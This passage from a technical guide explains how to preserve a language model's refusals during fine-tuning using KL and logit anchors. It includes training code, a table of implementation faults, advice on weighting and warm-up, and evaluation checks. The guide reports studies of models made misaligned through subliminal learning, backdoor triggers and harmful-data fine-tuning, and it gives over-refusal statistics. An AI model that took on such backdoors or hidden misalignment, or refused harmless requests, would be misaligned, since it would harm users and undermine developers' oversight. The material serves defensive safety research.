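A better approach is to keep the tail's total probability, 1 − *M*, as one extra category, "everything else". The penalty for an unchanged model is then zero. *Don't Ignore the Tail* (2026), a paper on distillation, also separates the top probabilities from the rest, but it is about teaching a model efficiently and doesn't show how well this preserves refusals.

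The extra category hides changes within the tail. If "Sure" is outside the stored list, its probability could rise to 1 − *M* at the expense of other unlisted tokens without raising the penalty. With *M* = 0.99, that limit is 1%, which is tolerable for many uses. The fine-tuned-to-aligned order loses more information because it depends on the aligned model's probabilities for tokens that the fine-tuned model has come to prefer, and the stored list may not include those tokens.

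The same problem can arise without a cache. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a distillation tool that receives only the most probable part of the teacher's distribution because the teacher runs on a separate server. When the last hidden state is available, storing it is better unless 1.6 GB is too much to store.

### One training step

The following simplified PyTorch code computes an aligned-to-fine-tuned KL penalty for a LoRA model. `answer_mask` is 1 on answer tokens and 0 on prompt tokens and padding.

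```python
# Task loss: the labels exclude prompt tokens
task_loss = model(**task_batch).loss

# Targets: adapter off, no gradients
inputs = {"input_ids": anchor.input_ids,
          "attention_mask": anchor.attention_mask}
with torch.no_grad(), model.disable_adapter():
    ref_logits = model(**inputs).logits[:, :-1]

# The model in training reads the same tokens
new_logits = model(**inputs).logits[:, :-1]

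ref_logp = ref_logits.float().log_softmax(-1)
new_logp = new_logits.float().log_softmax(-1)
kl = (ref_logp.exp() * (ref_logp - new_logp)).sum(-1)

mask = anchor.answer_mask[:, 1:]
anchor_loss = (kl * mask).sum() / mask.sum()

loss = task_loss + lam * anchor_loss
loss.backward()
optimizer.step()
optimizer.zero_grad()
```

The logits at each position predict the next token, so the code drops the last position from the logits and the first from the mask. A sample loss from Hugging Face uses the same shift and also runs the reference model without gradients. If the targets are cached, the stored values replace the reference model's forward pass.

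The penalty is an average over answer tokens. NVIDIA's *kd loss*, a ready-made function for the same divergence, also averages over valid tokens.

Memory can run out at this step even when the model weights fit. With eight anchor texts of 512 tokens, one set of logits takes 2.1 GB in 32-bit numbers, and the code creates several arrays of that size. NVIDIA's function can process the logits in chunks, which lowers peak memory use. Calling `backward()` separately on the task loss and on λ times the anchor loss also lowers it, and the gradients still add up to the same total.

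### Faults that spoil the anchor

If the starting model is also the reference, the penalty should be near zero before the first update. A starting value of 0.05 nats already suggests a problem, given that the divergence was 0.39 nats in the earlier three-token example, where the probability of refusing fell from 0.90 to 0.50. If the reference is an older checkpoint, the penalty should start at the divergence between that checkpoint and the starting model, which the developer can measure separately.

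Several faults pass this test, so each needs its own check.

| Fault | Penalty before the first update | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The two models receive different chat templates or system prompts | Usually well above zero | Compare the token numbers in both inputs |
| Both models receive the wrong template | Zero | Have the aligned model answer the exact anchor inputs and compare its refusals with those in normal use |
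| The penalty includes prompt tokens | Zero | Print the tokens that the mask selects |
| Dropout is on throughout the reference | Above zero | Run the same batch twice and look for different values |
| Dropout is on only inside the LoRA adapter | Zero | Run the same batch twice after some training |
| Training also changes the reference | Zero | Compare the reference's outputs on one batch before and after training |
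| The two models use different numerical precision | Small but not zero | Load both at the same precision |

Developers may deliberately use different system prompts in the task data and the anchor inputs. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) mentions earlier work in which developers left the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and restored it at inference, which helped preserve alignment. Even with this approach, it makes sense to keep the safety prompt in the anchor batch for both models.

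Including prompt tokens in the penalty weakens its effect on the response. If the system prompt and request take up 150 tokens and the refusal 50, λ has roughly a quarter of its intended effect on the refusal. The same mistake in the task loss trains the model to write users' requests as well as answer them.

Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) warns that this makes token probabilities impossible to reproduce and the KL penalty unreliable. The training recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024) turns dropout off for the same reason, and Hugging Face's DPO trainer turns it off by default in both the model being trained and the reference model. Dropout inside a LoRA adapter is easy to miss because the default initialisation makes the adapter's output zero at the start of training, whatever dropout does to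 its input.

If gradients flow into a separate reference model and the optimiser updates its weights, the penalty can fall because the reference moves towards the fine-tuned model. Training bias terms has a similar effect when the reference is the fine-tuned model with its adapter off. Running the reference under `torch.no_grad()` blocks gradients, but the reference still changes if it shares trained weights with the fine-tuned model.

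Some numerical noise is normal. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent logits between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. Rounding two sets of logits independently at that scale typically adds no more than about 0.001 nats to the divergence, although rounding in earlier layers can add more. NVIDIA's function converts logits to 32-bit numbers by default before computing the divergence, as the code above does. This avoids further rounding but can't recover precision already lost.

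Precision can also differ by accident. Hugging Face's DPO trainer loads the weights in 32-bit precision by default when the developer gives it a model's name, while a reference model that the developer loads separately normally takes its precision from the model's settings.

At the start of training, the penalty is near zero both when the anchor works and when the code mistakenly compares the model with itself. A short trial with λ = 0 can distinguish the two cases. If the anchor works, the penalty should rise as the model learns the task. If the penalty stays at exactly zero while the weights change, both passes are probably using the same weights.

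## Setting the strength and timing of the penalty

Once the targets are ready, a developer has to decide how heavily to weight the penalty against the task loss and when to apply it during training. Published values of the weight, λ, are a poor guide. One experiment on harmless data suggests that a gentle start to training can protect refusals more than the anchor does.

### Why λ doesn't carry over between methods

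The penalty strength λ multiplies a quantity whose units depend on the method.

| Method | What the penalty measures | λ |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty of Kaczér and colleagues | Nats, over the full vocabulary | 0.1 |
| Safety token regularisation | Squared change in the logits of refusal words | 1 or 2 |
| PACT, by Wang and colleagues | Nats, over 50 refusal words | 3 |
| Last-state anchor of Lu and colleagues | Squared distance between hidden states | 50 |

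The last value is 500 times the first, but that doesn't make the last anchor 500 times as strong, because the two values multiply different quantities. A divergence of 0.1 nats adds 0.01 to the loss in the first row, and a squared distance of 0.0002 adds the same amount in the last. Even with the same coefficient, two versions of the same penalty can differ in strength, because one may sum over tokens or dimensions where the other averages, or use prompts on which the model drifts more.

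The penalty's effective strength depends on the ratio of its gradient, multiplied by λ, to the gradient of the task loss. Most fine-tuning uses AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size. Multiplying the whole loss by ten therefore changes almost nothing, but multiplying only the penalty by ten can change the result a lot.

To compare two anchors fairly, a developer has to try several strengths of each and compare the results at equal safety or equal task performance. A single run of each at its default λ may show only that one default is stricter than the other.

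### Reading a sweep

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually clear sweep of penalty settings. It studies subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a hidden trait from training data that don't mention it. The researchers used a system prompt to make a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct malicious, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a fresh copy on up to 10,000 of them. The experiment is a stress test because the data look harmless but come from a malicious teacher. It measures harmful answers to open-ended questions, not whether the model stops refusing harmful requests.

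The table gives their results for six strengths of a KL penalty, averaged over three random seeds, with the standard deviation of the misaligned rate. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the accuracy lost per point of misalignment removed, relative to the row above.

| λ | Misaligned answers (%) | Task accuracy (%) | Accuracy lost per point removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.6 ± 2.4 | 99.9 | – |
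| 0.5 | 26.3 ± 1.1 | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 20.1 ± 3.8 | 96.4 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 13.6 ± 3.9 | 93.4 | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 9.9 ± 5.2 | 91.1 | 0.6 |
| 5.0 | 3.6 ± 3.2 | 87.6 | 0.6 |

The first increase in λ reduces accuracy only slightly but also does little for safety. After that, each point of safety gained lowers accuracy by about half a point, and this tradeoff doesn't suddenly worsen at any value of λ. No setting is therefore clearly best, and the choice depends on how much misalignment the developer will accept.

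Combining the two columns into one score hides that decision. If the score is accuracy minus the misaligned rate, λ = 5 scores highest. If accuracy counts double, the highest score goes to λ = 1.5, at which 13.6% of the answers are misaligned.

Each run produced at most 160 answers to eight questions, so one percentage point is fewer than two answers. The results at λ = 2 and λ = 5 overlap within their standard deviations, and a developer who needs a rate below 10% shouldn't rely on the average of 9.9%.

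Accuracy is measured on the training data, so the drop from 99.9% to 87.6% means that the model fits the teacher's sequences less closely, not necessarily that it is worse at new problems. For a real task, the second column should report accuracy on held-out examples.

### A penalty with an unpenalised band

Liu and colleagues' own method ignores small drift and penalises only drift along the unwanted trait. They prepare a fixed set of questions, each with some answers that express the trait and some that don't. For each question, they compute how much higher the model's average log-probability per token is for the answers that express the trait than for the others. They combine these differences into one score, weighted to separate the starting model's behaviour under trait-inducing system prompts from its behaviour under neutral ones.

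Let *d* be the change in this score since the start of training, and *h* half the width of the band. The penalty is

$$\lambda\Big[\max(0,\ d-h)^2 + \max(0,\ -h-d)^2\Big]$$

If *h* is 0.2, a drift of 0.15 incurs no penalty, and training proceeds as it would without an anchor. A drift of 0.5 exceeds *h* by 0.3, so with the paper's λ of 0.05 the penalty is 0.05 × 0.3² = 0.0045. The researchers set *h* to one standard error of the starting model's score, estimated from the variation across questions, and measure the drift every five training steps.

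In the malicious-teacher experiment, Liu and colleagues cut the misaligned rate from 29.5% to 6.4% with no loss of accuracy. They report that matching this rate with the KL penalty lowered accuracy by about 12 points. That figure comes from λ = 5, the only KL setting with a misaligned rate below 6.4%. Interpolating linearly between the results at λ = 2 and λ = 5 gives a loss of about 11 points at 6.4%, so the coarse sweep slightly exaggerates the gap.

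The method reduced accuracy more on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the hidden trait was a fondness for owls, it lowered the rate at which the model mentioned owls from 17.8% to 0.6%, but accuracy fell by 4.3 points.

The penalty worked about as well without the band, so the band doesn't explain its success. In one comparison in Qwen, standard fine-tuning gave an owl rate of 15.4%. The banded penalty lowered it to 2.0%, and a plain squared penalty on the same score, with no band, lowered it to 2.1%. Accuracy was the same to within 0.1 points. The advantage over KL therefore seems to come from penalising one specific change, and that requires knowing in advance which change to prevent.

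For refusals, the comparable score would be how much more likely the model is to refuse a harmful request than to comply. A band around the starting value of this score would allow small changes in wording. But a wide band would also allow a small loss of refusals on every run, so its width needs to be chosen as carefully as λ.

Liu and colleagues also tested a version without λ, in which the user instead chooses how much drift to allow, a setting that is easier to interpret. Before each update, the code predicts the resulting drift. If the predicted drift is outside the band, the code removes just enough of the update to bring it back to the edge. All 30 runs, covering two models and five animal preferences, ended inside the band. In Qwen, the owl rate fell to 0.3%.

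### The first ten steps

Anchors have little effect while drift is small, which can be when most of the damage happens. In Qi and colleagues' runs on harmless data, described earlier, the first ten of more than 600 steps produced 86% of the final rise in attack success on Samsum and 90% on SQL Create Context. At 64 examples per step, the model had seen only 640 examples by then.

The damage came more gradually in the runs of Cao and colleagues, but Guo and colleagues needed only 100 harmless examples to break refusals.

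A learning-rate warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually, is the simplest way to keep the first updates small. Qi and colleagues used a ten-step warm-up with their first-token constraint for this reason, then tested the two separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI in percent, as judged by GPT-4. The last three rows are stress tests with harmful data.

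| Training data | Before | Standard | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| SQL Create Context | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Harmful examples | 1.5 | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Identity shifting | 0.0 | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 1.7 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 |

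On Samsum, nearly all of the protection came from the warm-up. The constraint alone prevented almost no damage, and adding it to the warm-up improved the result by only 0.6 points. On SQL Create Context, either was enough alone, so comparing "standard" with "both" can't show which one prevented the damage. Fine-tuning on GSM8K did little damage under any setting.

The harmful examples gave the opposite result. The warm-up alone did not help, the constraint alone removed about two thirds of the attack's effect, and the two together removed nearly all of it. The researchers conclude that most of the safety improvement comes from the constraint, which is true for the harmful examples and the backdoor but not for Samsum.

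The warm-up also left accuracy on GSM8K almost unchanged, at 41.6% compared with 41.7% without it, while the constraint lowered accuracy to about 37%. A warm-up also helped the safety-deepened version of the same model, which Qi and colleagues had trained to recover from harmful openings. After fine-tuning on Samsum, the warm-up alone reduced that version's attack success rate from 2.1% to 0.6%, while the warm-up and constraint together reduced it to 1.2%.

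Surprisingly, a ten-step warm-up protects a model through hundreds of later steps at the full learning rate. In a 600-step run, the warm-up removes less than 1% of the total training, so it can't work simply by training less. The way AdamW scales its updates may explain the effect. AdamW divides each weight's update by an estimate of that weight's gradient size. At the first step, this estimate comes from a single batch, and dividing by it makes nearly every weight move by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. A warm-up shrinks these movements until the estimates have improved. If this is right, part of the damage comes from how the optimiser starts rather than from anything the task requires.

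Other training settings can matter as much. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* reports that choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5%, with no anchor and no loss of task performance. The experiments used Llama models and harmless instruction data, including Alpaca and Dolly. The exact rates are uncertain because they are based on keyword matching. The paper then adds a moving average of the model's weights during training, which smooths changes in the weights and retains part of the original model. It reports that this outperforms defences that need extra safety data.

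A fair baseline for any anchor on harmless data therefore has a warm-up and a tuned learning rate. Without them, researchers may credit the anchor with preventing damage that they would have prevented on their own. Very short runs need a shorter warm-up, since a run of ten steps would otherwise end before reaching its full learning rate.

The penalty can also follow a schedule during training. ProCon's strong early penalty protected refusals even after it ended. The penalty's strength can separately vary by token position, as it does in the first-token constraint.

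### Letting the strength adapt

A fixed λ can be too weak when the task threatens refusals and needlessly strong when it doesn't. Hossain and colleagues, who anchored guard models during harmless fine-tuning, therefore adjust λ as training proceeds. Every 20 steps, they compute the cosine *s* between the gradient of the task loss and the gradient of the penalty. A value of −1 means that the two pull in opposite directions. The update is

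$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda\Big(1 - \frac{s}{2}\Big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow 0.95\,\lambda + 0.05\,\lambda_{\text{new}}$$

with λ_new kept between 0.0001 and 1. If the gradients conflict completely, λ_new is 1.5 times the old value. If they agree completely, it is half.

The smoothing in the second formula makes the adjustment much weaker than this suggests. Together, the formulas multiply λ by 1 − 0.025*s, so even total conflict raises it by only 2.5% per check. Training made three passes over 2,000 examples, with 32 examples per update. That gives about 188 updates and nine checks, which could raise λ from its starting value of 0.1 to at most 0.125. If the code counts every small batch of eight as a step, λ could reach 0.25. Either way, λ stayed within a narrow range, so the recovery of Granite Guardian's refusals is weak evidence for adaptive strength.

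Another problem is that the rule keeps raising λ in long runs, even if the model is already safe enough. When training reaches a balance between task and penalty, their gradients cancel out, so they point in exactly opposite directions, which is scored as maximum conflict under the rule. Batch noise softens the effect, but the final penalty strength still depends partly on how long training lasts.

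The penalty's strength could also depend on the estimated harmfulness of each training batch. A judge model or classifier could score the batch, and a high score would strengthen the penalty. This makes sense for poisoned data. But benign fine-tuning can also erode refusals, and its batches should all score as harmless, so the penalty would stay at its weakest.

For harmless data, a better signal is the drift on harmful anchor prompts. If the developer allows a divergence of 0.02 nats on those prompts, the code could multiply λ by 1.5 whenever the measured divergence exceeds that limit and divide it by 1.5 whenever the divergence falls below half the limit. Unlike the cosine rule, this rule stops raising λ once the model is close enough to the reference. It needs enough prompts per measurement to keep λ from following random noise, and a minimum λ so that the anchor is still active when drift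 begins.

### Choosing by a limit

An average penalty can hide serious failures on a few requests. Suppose an anchor set has 100 harmful requests. One model diverges by 0.02 nats on each, and another diverges by 1 nat on two and not at all on the rest. Their average penalties are equal, but the second model may no longer refuse those two requests.

*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes limiting the share of such failures directly. It treats fine-tuning as a chance-constrained problem, which means improving task performance while keeping the probability of a safety regression below a set limit. The number of regressions changes in jumps, which gives no useful gradient, so the method trains on a smooth substitute. In the paper's experiments, this improved task performance and reduced regressions compared with weighted penalties and standard constrained training.

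A developer can apply the same principle to an ordinary anchor by using a limit to choose λ. Taking the steps in the following order avoids crediting the anchor with improvements that better training settings would have achieved.

1. Before any training, write down the largest acceptable rise in attack success and in over-refusal. The test set has to be large enough to detect it. With 300 harmful prompts and a true rate of 2%, chance alone typically shifts the measured rate by about 0.8 points, so a limit of half a point would be meaningless.
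2. Set λ to zero and tune the learning rate, batch size and number of steps, with a warm-up. If every seed stays within the limits, the task may not need an anchor.
3. In one of these runs, record how large the penalty would have been, and use that to choose the range of λ. If it reaches 0.2 nats while the task loss is around 1, values from 0.05 to 5 would make the anchor's share of the loss between 1% and 100% of the task's.
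4. Train with five or six values across that range, each about three times the last, using at least three seeds for each. Keep the warm-up and the number of steps the same throughout.
5. Discard every value of λ at which any seed breaks a limit, then take the one with the best task score on held-out data. If the gap to the next weaker value is wide, try one in between.
6. Retune the learning rate at the chosen λ, since the anchor may allow a higher one, and check the limits again.
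7. If no value meets the limits at an acceptable task score, change the anchor prompts or what the anchor compares. A stronger penalty on the wrong prompts mostly costs task performance.

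## Checking whether the anchor held

When a developer uses one set of test prompts to pick λ, the chosen run's good score is partly luck, so the finished model needs testing on new prompts. A low attack success rate shows that the model is fairly safe, but a comparison is needed to tell whether the anchor made it so. The table lists the checks in the order to run them.

| Check | Failure it catches |
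|---|---|
| The same run without the anchor | There was no damage to prevent |
| Harmful prompts unlike the anchors | The model matches its anchors and little else |
| Harmless and borderline prompts | The model refuses too much |
| Task score against the unanchored run | The model is safe because it learned little |
| Reading whole answers | A refusal opening hides harmful content |
| Further training without the penalty | The protection ends when the penalty does |

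### Was there any damage to prevent?

The control run should differ from the anchored one only in having λ = 0. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) shows that small differences in procedure matter. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained the Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models on three harmless tasks in turn: code completion, summaries in German and science questions. Their protected runs added 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 examples, which changed the batches and raised the number of updates per task from 936 to 1,032. A matched control kept the safety examples in the batches but left them out of the loss. Its average attack success differed from that of ordinary fine-tuning by up to 3.3 points, more than some of the gains that papers credit to a defence.

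Sometimes the control run is as safe as the anchored one. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models for emergent misalignment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, and only 2 became misaligned consistently across seeds. On the other 10, a useless anchor could easily look successful. Misalignment also appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so checkpoints from the control run can show whether stopping earlier would be enough to prevent it. The control run can also show that a defence does harm, as Vaccine did on harmless medical data in *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*.

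Apparent safety damage can also come from errors by the model judging the answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. After training, Llama Guard 3 flagged 35.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers to harmful prompts, up from 6.8%. But training on ARC had taught models to answer even harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge often misclassified these meaningless answers as harmful. An anchor that only kept the model writing sentences would have appeared to prevent a lot of harm. The researchers recommend measuring the answers' perplexity under a separate language model, since incoherent text has high perplexity.

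### Which differences are too small to read

Suppose a test has 330 harmful prompts, as HEx-PHI does. If the model's true rate of harmful answers is *p*, chance in the choice of prompts gives the measured rate a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{330}}$$

The third column of the table shows how far apart two rates near *p* must be for a 95% interval for their difference to exclude zero, if each model answers a separate set of 330 prompts.

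| True rate | Standard error (points) | Gap needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 7.6 |

Both models normally answer the same prompts, so a more sensitive test is possible. Suppose the unanchored model gives 17 harmful answers (5.2%) and the anchored model gives 10 (3.0%). The exact McNemar test, which Nikkumbh and colleagues used, excludes prompts where both answers are harmful or both are harmless, because they don't contribute to the difference. It then computes the probability that a fair coin would split the remaining prompts at least as unevenly as the models did.

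| Harmful answers from | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 7 | 9 |
| Only the unanchored model | 10 | 8 |
| Only the anchored model | 3 | 1 |
| Probability under a fair coin | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The totals are the same in both cases, but only case B passes the usual 0.05 threshold. Readers can't tell the cases apart if a paper reports only the two percentages. A net difference of five prompts (1.5 points) can't pass, even if all five favour the anchor. On Samsum, the 0.6 points that Qi and colleagues' constraint added to a warm-up correspond to two prompts. Even zero harmful answers out of 330 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.9%.

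These calculations account only for variation from the choice of prompts. Retraining the same model with another seed can change the rate much more, by up to 26 points in Cao and colleagues' runs, so each side of the comparison needs several seeds.

### Harmful prompts unlike the anchors

The next test uses harmful requests from categories, sources and languages that the anchor set doesn't contain. Nikkumbh and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Tiny Aya, which they trained on harmless English, Korean and Chinese instructions using SafeGrad, the gradient-surgery method of Yi and colleagues. The anchor set held 47 of the model's own refusals (18 in English, 13 in Korean and 16 in Chinese). The table shows what percentage of answers to other harmful prompts the safety classifier flagged, averaged over three seeds.

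| Language | Before | Standard fine-tuning | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| Korean | 5.2 | 17.9 | 9.5 |
| Chinese | 8.6 | 12.9 | 8.5 |
| Swahili (not in training) | 6.2 | 6.5 | 5.2 |

The model looked safer in English than before fine-tuning, but in Korean the classifier still flagged nearly twice as many answers as before, even though the anchor set included Korean refusals. Testing only in English would have missed this. The anchor and test prompts also came from the same benchmark, MultiJail, so the experiment provides little evidence about other kinds of harm.

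Some of the remaining rise may come from the classifier. The researchers also ran it on answers to harmless Korean prompts, where it should rarely flag anything. It flagged 5.5 points more of them after standard fine-tuning and 3.3 points more after SafeGrad. If the fine-tuned model's style caused all of these extra flags, the Korean rise on harmful prompts shrinks from 12.7 points to 7.2 under standard fine-tuning and from 4.4 to about 1 under SafeGrad. The correction is rough, because the harmless prompts look alarming and nobody read the answers. But the check takes little work, and whether we conclude that the anchor protected Korean partly or almost fully depends on it.

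The result can also depend on the source of the prompts, so a check should use at least two benchmarks. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the model's harmfulness ended well below its starting level on SORRY-Bench but above it on prompts from BeaverTails.

### Over-refusal

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared two ways of using the same 500 safety examples, 350 of them harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. The first method trains on the text of the answers, and the second is an anchor that penalises the squared difference between the model's logits and the original model's along those answers. The table gives percentages after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. OR-Bench-Hard, like XSTest, consists of harmless requests that look harmful.

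| Model and training | Attack success, HarmBench | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| Matched control | 71.2 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Logit anchor | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| Answer text | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama, before | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Matched control | 41.7 | 3.5 | 8.3 |
| Logit anchor | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
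| Answer text | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

Training on the text is by far the best method if attack success is the only measure. But it also made Mistral refuse two thirds of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. The task scores didn't reflect these refusals, since Mistral's final code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method.

The logit anchor kept both models close to where they started, so Mistral complied with nearly half of the harmful requests and Llama refused three quarters of OR-Bench-Hard. Fine-tuning without the anchor had mostly removed Llama's over-refusal. Checking over-refusal therefore requires comparing the anchored model with both the starting model and the unanchored control. Llama's anchored rate is 2.5 points above the starting model's but 67 points above the control's, and a user who would otherwise have had the unanchored model will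 notice the larger difference.

Over-refusal has to be tested on each model, because the same method can affect it differently from one model to another. Nikkumbh and colleagues detected no change in Tiny Aya's refusals of harmless English prompts when they used SafeGrad. In IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, the refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 9.6% to between 21.6% and 25.2%, depending on the seed.

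### Comparing runs at equal task performance

A strong anchor slows learning, so after the same number of steps the anchored model may be safer only because it has learned less. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose training settings by task performance before comparing safety. They tested SafeLoRA, which isn't an anchor because it adjusts the weights after training, but the same problem applies. For each dataset, they picked the most accurate LoRA checkpoint, then both the safest and the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoints. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B in percent, with Llama Guard 3 judging responses to 1,840 harmful prompts.

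| Checkpoint | GSM8K accuracy | Harmful answers | Science accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9 | 5.1 | 48.1 | 5.1 |
| LoRA, most accurate | 68.5 | 6.9 | 74.1 | 3.6 |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 49.7 | 2.5 | 67.7 | 3.3 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8 | 3.2 | 69.9 | 6.7 |

On GSM8K, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint gained only about a sixth as much accuracy as LoRA, so its 2.5% rate of harmful answers is weak evidence for SafeLoRA. The most accurate checkpoint can be fairly compared with LoRA, and it still gave fewer than half as many harmful answers. On the science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint was less accurate than LoRA and gave more harmful answers. Reporting only the safest checkpoints could make SafeLoRA look like an improvement on both datasets.

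Comparing the anchored and unanchored runs after a fixed number of steps can mislead in either direction. In these experiments, harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes over the data and fell later, so a slower run may just be at an earlier point on the same curve. It is better to save checkpoints from both runs, choose a target score on held-out task data, and compare safety at the point where each run first reaches it. If the anchored run never reaches that score, that is worth reporting too. It would not be unusual, since Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues found a consistent trade-off between capabilities and alignment across seven methods in *Selective Generalization*.

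### Reading past the opening

Many evaluations count an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a list. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) used a list that includes "I cannot", "I apologize" and "I don't", then had human judges review the answers. Without that review, an answer that begins "I cannot recommend this, but" and goes on to give instructions would count as safe.

This error makes anchors look more effective than they are, because many of them preserve the opening of a refusal better than the rest of it. Tian and colleagues use separate objectives for preserving the initial response and for training on the complete refusal, and most of their model's confident refusal openings were still followed by harmful content. Replacing the phrase list with a classifier reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that guard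 models can judge a harmful answer safe because it also contains a refusal, and that smaller guard models are generally more prone to this mistake.

One remedy is to have the classifier judge each answer twice, once in full and once without its first sentence, and to read every answer where the verdicts differ. People should also read a random sample of the rest, without knowing which run produced each answer. A length limit that cuts answers off early prevents both the classifier and the readers from judging the whole answer. Nikkumbh and colleagues capped answers at 256 tokens, then regenerated the cut-off ones with a higher limit to check that their result held.

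More than one person should read the answers, because readers can disagree. For Granite, the share of Korean answers the classifier flagged rose from 19.2% to 40.3%. Two readers found no rise in the answers they saw, while two others did. The first reader, one of the researchers, could often guess from an answer's length which model had written it, so the samples should match answers by length where possible.

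### What a low penalty shows

Training directly reduces the anchor penalty, so a low value mainly shows that the optimiser worked. The penalty measures drift only on the anchor prompts and only in the quantity that the anchor compares. Lu and colleagues also found that total drift, in both weights and hidden states, can stay constant while harmful answers become more common.

The *DataShield* results suggest that divergence on harmful prompts outside the anchor set is more informative. How far the representations of harmful requests have moved towards the harmless side at the template's last token is also more informative. This shift tracked refusals in Cao and colleagues' runs.

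Similarity to the original refusal direction is less reliable. In Mistral, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured a cosine similarity of 0.74 after standard fine-tuning and 0.72 after training on the safety text, yet attack success was 69.6% after standard fine-tuning and 1.0% after training on the text. With the logit anchor, similarity was 0.98 and attack success was 46.7%. Similarity reflects how close a model stays to its starting point, but it doesn't show whether that point was safe or whether moving away from it made the model safer. In Llama, removing the model's current refusal direction eliminated 71% of refusals after the logit anchor but only 6% after training on the text, so the model trained on the text must have refused largely by other means. Geometric drift also didn't explain the recovery of WildGuard, one of the guard models that Hossain and colleagues anchored.

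Drift measures are still useful for deciding which answers to read first. A developer can rank held-out harmful prompts by how far the fine-tuned model diverges from the aligned model on each one, and start with the largest divergences.

### Removing the penalty

A finished model carries no penalty with it. If someone fine-tunes it again, the new training can undo what the anchor preserved. Suppose anchored training has settled, so that the two gradients balance:

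$$\nabla L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{anchor}} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad -\nabla L_{\text{task}} = \lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{anchor}}$$

Without the penalty, gradient descent moves the weights along −∇L_task, which by the equation is the direction in which the anchor loss rises fastest. More training on the same data therefore starts by undoing the anchor. This is the worst case, because real runs rarely converge completely and new data would have a different gradient.

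Soligo, Turner and colleagues found such a reversal in a stress test. A KL penalty had kept a model trained on harmful data from becoming broadly misaligned, but the misalignment spread after a minimal amount of further training without the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues, who describe the result, give no figures for how much training it took. They also report the team's explanation for why misalignment tends to become general: a generally misaligned model needs a smaller weight change than a narrowly misaligned one and is a more stable solution. If so, the penalty was keeping the model at a narrow solution that ordinary training would move it away from.

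Defences that developers apply before releasing a model face the same difficulty. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) built six of them into four chat models, then trained each model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes. None of the six was a KL penalty. In all 72 runs, the model ended more harmful than it began, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. In most cases, the defences at best delayed the damage. At the highest learning rate, the defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one. One defence kept harmfulness below 0.07 in Zephyr-7B, though that version was much less capable from the start.

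Both results come from harmful data, and the evidence on harmless data is more encouraging. ProCon's strong early penalty still protected refusals after ten passes without it. In the three-task experiment of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, the anchor stayed on in every round and compared the model with the original, not with the previous round's model. Llama's attack success rate ended at 4.9%. Without an anchor, the effect of a task depended on what came before it. When the science questions came first, training on them raised Llama's rate from 5.8% to 10.4%, while the sequences that ended with them finished at an average of 47.7%. A model that passes its tests after one round may therefore be closer to losing its refusals than the results suggest.

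A developer who expects another round of fine-tuning should keep the anchor prompts, stored targets and original reference for reuse. Before release, the developer would also do well to train copies of the model further without the penalty, one on the same data and one on ordinary instructions such as Alpaca, and test refusals every few steps. The unanchored control should get the same extra training. If the anchored and unanchored models become equally harmful within a few dozen steps, the anchor has protected only this version of the model, and anyone who receives the weights needs to know that.
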